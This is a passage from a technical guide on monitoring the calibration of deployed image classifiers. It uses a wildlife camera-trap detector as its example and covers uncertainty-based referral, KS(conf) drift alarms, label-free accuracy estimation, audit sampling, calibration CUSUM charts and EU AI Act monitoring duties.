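Some users refer the least certain images to a person instead of setting fixed cutoffs. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* reports an early test of this on retinal photographs. Referring the most uncertain 20% of images left the network with at least 90% accuracy on the rest, compared with about 87% when 20% were removed at random.

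Referral depends on the classifier giving uncertain scores to the images it is likely to misclassify. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, studied this using data on diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the retinal studies described earlier. They varied the network's architecture, the method of estimating uncertainty and the amount of training data, and found that referral worked much better when the network was well calibrated. Calibration may not have been the cause, since a better-trained network may be better at both calibration and referral. But they also found that recalibrating a trained network helped referral pick out the images that were hard to classify, which is more direct evidence that calibration itself improves referral.

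Recalibration can improve the choice of which photographs to refer, as the wildlife example shows. On the held-out camera, the detector misclassifies 22% of the photographs that score 0.1 and 32% of those that score 0.9, although the two scores look equally certain because they are equally far from 0.5. Logistic recalibration changes the scores to 0.23 and 0.69, so the project would now refer the photographs that originally scored 0.9 first. Temperature scaling would not change the order in a two-class problem, because it moves both scores towards 0.5 by the same amount. A project that refers a fixed share of its photographs would therefore refer the same ones as before.

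A referral system also needs an acceptance limit for the images it keeps, stated alongside the share it keeps. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a survey of connected medical devices, calls for reporting both, and Mardhani warns against reading results on the accepted cases as results for all patients. A classifier can always look better by referring more images. Srivastava and colleagues found that even a high referral rate may not remove confident mistakes.

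### Keeping a record for each camera

After approval, monitoring starts with a log. For every photograph, the log should record the camera's make and model, its firmware version (the software inside the camera), its mode, such as day or night, the classifier version, and the logit. It should also include photographs that have no score.

A firmware update can shift the scores even though the camera looks the same, as in the mammography simulation described earlier. Compression settings can also change unnoticed, and the survey of connected medical devices recommends repeating calibration checks after a change in compression or a move to another site. A simple rule is to treat any new combination of model, firmware and mode as unapproved until it has passed a small labelled test.

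Results should be kept separate for each camera, because a newly installed one usually supplies only a small share of a project's pictures and pooling would hide its faults. Totals for each camera type are also worth keeping, since the combined labels from ten cameras with the same new firmware can be enough to detect a problem long before any one camera has enough.

### Alarms that need no labels

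The second layer watches the scores themselves, which cost nothing to collect. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, look for changes in a classifier's confidence, meaning the score of the predicted class. A single image is weak evidence. When they showed five networks photographs of unfamiliar animals, a familiar image had the higher confidence of a random pair only 54% to 64% of the time. Their method therefore tests whole batches:

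1. While someone is present to confirm that conditions are normal, collect the confidence scores of a reference set of images.
2. For each later batch, such as a day's pictures, calculate the share of scores at or below every possible value, and do the same for the reference set.
3. Find the largest difference between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which gives the method its name.
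4. Raise an alarm if the difference is above a threshold.

For a batch of m images and a much larger reference set, the threshold is approximately

√(−0.5 × log(α / 2) / m)

where α is the chance of a false alarm in each batch. With 1,000 images, the threshold is 0.043 for α = 0.05 and 0.051 for α = 0.01.

With batches of 1,000 and α = 0.01, KS(conf) detected every change that Sun and Lampert tried in their main comparison, including ten kinds of animal absent from training. A simpler test, which raised an alarm when the average confidence fell too low, missed four of the ten completely. For instance, the networks were more confident than usual on photographs of bobcats. KS(conf) also detected batches consisting of one repeated image, so it is useful for catching a camera that has frozen.

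Sun and Lampert then simulated camera faults and recorded how many images the test needed to detect each fault every time. They tried batches of up to 10,000 images.

| Simulated fault | Most responsive network | Least responsive network |
|---|---|---|
| Slight blur (width 1 pixel) | 300 | 3,000 |
| Stronger blur (width 2 pixels) | 30 | 300 |
| Faint noise (5 on a scale of 0 to 255) | Not detected | Not detected |
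| Moderate noise (20 on the same scale) | 300 | 10,000 |
| Brightness halved | 500 | Not detected |
| Red and blue swapped | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% of pixels dead | 300 | 5,000 |

The network whose confidence changed least was also the most accurate of the five. Its predictions may have stayed accurate more often on the damaged images, but stable confidence doesn't prove that. On images made entirely of random black and white pixels, the same network was more confident on average than on real photographs, and it classified every one of them as a window screen.

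Calibration can fail even when the distribution of scores hardly changes. On the familiar wildlife camera, 30% of photographs score 0.1 and 10% score 0.5. On the held-out camera, the figures are 25% and 15%, and each of the other three scores is as common on one camera as on the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is therefore only 0.05. If the project compares 1,000 photographs from each camera, the 5% threshold is about 0.061, so the test raises no alarm. With a much larger reference set, the threshold drops to 0.043 and the test would raise an alarm, though not at the stricter 1% level. In either case, the test cannot detect the most serious error, because exactly 30% of photographs score 0.9 on both cameras, while the share of them that contain an animal falls from 89% to 68%.

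An alarm can also go off when calibration is still good. In a season when animals come closer to the camera, more photographs may rightly score 0.9. Bursts also cause false alarms unless the project uses only one frame per capture event. The best reference set usually comes from the camera's own approval test, since the aim after approval is to notice when that camera changes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

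Other methods go further and use unlabelled scores to estimate how often a classifier is right. The simplest takes the average confidence as the estimated accuracy, which is correct if the confidence scores are calibrated. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, compared this with three methods that first make an adjustment on labelled images from the familiar source:

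- Temperature scaling chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the familiar images.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the familiar images.
- Thresholded confidence finds the cutoff at which the share of familiar images above it equals the accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same cutoff is the estimate.

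The methods were tested on a skin lesion classifier, using artificially damaged images and six collections from other institutions. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The last column shows results for the held-out wildlife camera, where the detector's true accuracy is 65%, compared with 79% on the familiar camera.

| Method | Error, artificial damage | Error, other institutions | Estimate for the held-out camera |
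|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 20.1 | 78% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.9 | 12.1 | 77% |
| Difference of confidences | 4.6 | 15.3 | 77% |
| Thresholded confidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 74% |

All four methods did worse when the images came from a different institution than when they were artificially damaged, and all four would miss most of the drop in accuracy on the held-out wildlife camera. Fitting a separate cutoff for each predicted class lowered the error of thresholded confidence from 7.1 to 5.8 points, but this difference could be due to chance.

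*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves the tool by combining several measures of confidence and adjusting each one class by class. The new version estimates sensitivity, precision and AUROC as well as accuracy. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification compared with earlier methods. It still relies on a link between confidence and accuracy learned from familiar images, and that link may not hold for an unfamiliar camera.

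*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) drops that assumption but needs another. It explains why confidence-based estimates underestimate a detector's error rate after conditions change, and proposes measuring how far the detector's outputs have moved from the mix of classes in the training labels. This gave better estimates on measured radar data. However, the method relies mainly on overall distributions, and the paper leaves open how well it would work if errors rose sharply while the mix of classes stayed the same. The wildlife example is close to that case, since animals are about equally common on both cameras.

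Choosing between models is easier. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels. In its best result, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were swapped. A correct ranking helps a hospital choose a model, but even the top model's scores may be too high for the hospital's purposes.

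A fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to label some photographs early. A steady estimate is a poor reason to stop labelling.

### Labelling a random audit sample

The third layer is an audit sample, a random sample of images from a camera in use that people label to check the scores. It is the only one of the three that measures calibration directly.

Projects often have plenty of labels already, but for an unrepresentative set of images. The wildlife project's staff label photographs that score 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 as part of their normal work. On the held-out camera, the serious errors are at 0.9, among photographs that nobody opens. The observed frequencies at the three lower scores are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.56, so the staff's labels understate the problem. User complaints overstate it, because people report the mistakes they notice and rarely report that a score was right.

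The sample therefore has to include both accepted and discarded photographs, but it doesn't have to cover all scores equally. Calibration concerns the frequency at a given score, so the project can label a larger share of the photographs that score 0.9 without biasing the observed frequency there, as long as it chooses among them at random. It would need to reweight the bins only to calculate an overall figure such as the ECE. Choosing photographs for any other reason, such as how clear they look, would bias the result.

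### The calibration CUSUM chart

Audit labels arrive a few at a time, so a reliability diagram redrawn from each month's labels may have too small a sample to show a fault that is obvious over three months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence as it arrives. Manufacturers have used these charts since the 1950s to detect drift in production processes. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapt the chart to calibration in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. Their version needs only scores and labels, so it also works with a commercial classifier whose inner workings are secret.

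The user first chooses a kind of miscalibration that would be important to catch. If p is the score, the chart compares it with an alternative probability

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

On the log-odds scale this is a straight line, where γ is the calibration slope and log δ is the intercept. When δ = 1 and γ = 1, g equals p. A γ of 0.5 describes overconfident scores. A δ of 0.5 describes scores that are too high throughout, with the event's actual odds half what the scores imply.

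Each labelled image then contributes

W = log(probability of its label according to g / probability of its label according to p)

which is positive when the label fits the alternative better than it fits the original score. The chart keeps a running sum that starts at 0 and can never fall below it:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

If several images arrive at the same time point, their contributions are added. Because the running sum cannot go below zero, a long period of good calibration does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

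Take a photograph with a score of 0.9 and an alternative with γ = 0.5 and δ = 1. The alternative probability is 0.75. If the photograph contains an animal, its contribution is log(0.75 / 0.9) = −0.18. If it is empty, the contribution is log(0.25 / 0.1) = 0.92. On the held-out camera, 68% of these photographs contain an animal, so the average contribution is

0.68 × (−0.18) + 0.32 × 0.92 = 0.17

and the sum climbs steadily. On the familiar camera, where 89% contain an animal, the average is −0.06, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

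The choice of photographs affects how soon the alarm comes. If the project audits held-out photographs at random, the sum rises by only 0.07 per photograph. If it uses only the labels from routine checks, at scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the sum rises by about 0.015 per photograph, so the project would need roughly eleven times as many labels to raise an alarm as it would if it audited photographs that score 0.9.

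#### When to raise the alarm

The sum will sometimes rise by chance, so the chart needs a control limit. Instead of fixing one limit in advance, Franck and colleagues recalculate it at every time point by simulation, to suit the scores that have actually arrived:

1. Take the scores at the current time point and draw 5,000 sets of invented labels, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated.
2. Calculate the contribution W for each set.
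3. Add each one to a simulated sum from the previous time point, chosen at random from those that had stayed within the limit.
4. Set the new limit so that a share α of the simulated sums lies above it.

The chance of a false alarm is then about α at each time point, and a calibrated classifier runs for about 1/α time points before its first false alarm.

They tested this in simulations with α = 0.005 (one in 200) and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the average number of time points until the alarm.

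| Actual calibration | One image per time point | Three images per time point |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 225–234 | 207–212 |
| Odds twice as high as the scores imply | 37 | 20 |
| Odds half as high as the scores imply | 38 | 19 |
| Slope of 2 (too cautious) | 43 | 18 |
| Slope of 0.5 (overconfident) | 28 | 16 |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. With one image per time point, a tenth of the calibrated runs had a false alarm within about 40 time points, so an early alarm at this setting is weak evidence by itself. The simulated fault also always matched the chart's alternative hypothesis, and detection would be slower if it did not.

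#### A test on small photographs

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They imagined a nature reserve whose staff want to know when a vehicle appears. They trained a network and recalibrated its scores without any pictures of birds or aeroplanes. The first 3,500 pictures monitored were of kinds used in training, and after that half were of birds or aeroplanes.

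With γ = 0.5 and a very strict α of one in 100,000, the chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 pictures and raised one at picture 3,533, after 33 pictures from the new mix. About 16 of those 33 would have been birds or aeroplanes. On the network's raw scores, the sum began climbing immediately because those scores were badly overconfident. The chart is therefore useful only after approval, on scores that are already calibrated.

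Of the four versions of the chart, those designed to catch overconfidence or scores that were too low detected the change, while those designed to catch excessive caution or scores that were too high did not. A project that can't predict how calibration will fail should run all four and accept more false alarms. For an unfamiliar camera, overconfidence is the best single guess, since it appeared in most of the studies described earlier.

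The case study introduced new kinds of object, not a new camera, and the change was abrupt and affected half the pictures. Franck and colleagues expect a slower response when new kinds of object appear only occasionally. Gradual fogging of a lens would presumably also take longer to detect.

### Bursts, late labels and many cameras

The chart assumes that images are independent, but a camera-trap burst can violate this assumption within seconds. If one burst contains five empty frames that all score 0.9, each adds 0.92 to the sum, for a total of 4.6. Suppose the project uses a fixed limit of 4, a simpler scheme than the simulated one, and audits only photographs that score 0.9. A calibrated camera would then exceed the limit about once in every 1,000 photographs, but this single burst would exceed it immediately. As with KS(conf), the solution is to use one frame per capture event.

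**Late labels** delay the alarm by as long as they take to arrive, which can be weeks if they depend on a laboratory test. They can also distort the chart, because labellers finish the clear photographs first, so the early labels come mostly from photographs on which the classifier is more often right. The project should wait until it has labelled a whole week's sample and then enter it as one time point. It should also keep a record of photographs that nobody can label, because a growing number of them is also a warning.

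False alarms increase with the number of cameras. Suppose a project has 100 calibrated cameras and each month audits 25 photographs from each camera that score 0.9. With a limit of 4, it can expect two or three false alarms a month. A camera as badly calibrated as the held-out one would exceed the limit after about 25 photographs, or one month.

Raising the limit to 6 reduces false alarms to about one per 8,000 photographs, or one every three months across the whole project. The chart would then need about 37 photographs from the faulty camera, or six weeks, to raise an alarm. Accepting slower detection for fewer false alarms makes sense for a wildlife survey, though perhaps not for a clinic. Sun and Lampert cite studies in which operators who got too many false alarms began to ignore them or switched the system off, so a very sensitive chart may protect users less than a moderately sensitive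 one.

A chart for each camera type uses the labels from all cameras of that type and can detect a shared fault, such as a bad firmware update, within days. It can miss a fault in a single unit for the same reason that a pooled reliability diagram can. Large projects will want both kinds of chart.

### What to do after an alarm

The project should first stop accepting and discarding that camera's photographs automatically, then look for the cause. Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating the scores without finding out why they stopped matching the observed frequencies. They suggest asking whether somebody updated the classifier without recalibrating it, whether the weather, season or time of day differs from the training conditions, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. With a camera, the project should also check for changes in firmware, compression or position, and for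 a dirty or misaligned lens. It can answer some of these questions immediately from the log, and often the rest from the photographs that pushed the sum up.

The next step is to label a fresh random sample, because the labels that set off the alarm come from a period when errors were unusually frequent and so tend to overstate the problem. If the fresh sample meets the acceptance limits, the alarm was probably false, and the project can restart the chart at zero. If it does not, the project again chooses between recalibrating, retraining and refusing the camera, followed by a new approval test.

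Some decisions made before the alarm may need correcting. The last date the sum was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the trouble began, so the project should recheck the photographs it accepted or discarded after that date.

### Monitoring required by law

A wildlife survey can decide for itself how much to monitor. Makers of medical products and some other systems have legal duties.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release. Under *Chapter IX* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must collect and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. They must do this according to a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act does not prescribe a particular calibration test.

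*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the timetable and some of the details. The European Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a compulsory template. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that a monitoring system and a plan are still required.

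The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the duties to monitor products and report serious incidents have applied to providers of AI in most regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which of those products count as high-risk don't apply until 2028, so it is hard to say what the duties require in the meantime.

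Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that adds support for a new camera type would have to consider whether that counts as a significant design change. Most of the detailed technical standards are also still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management.

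The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. A score of 0.9 that should have been 0.68 does not look like a malfunction, so a manufacturer that waited for incident reports could miss the problem for a long time.
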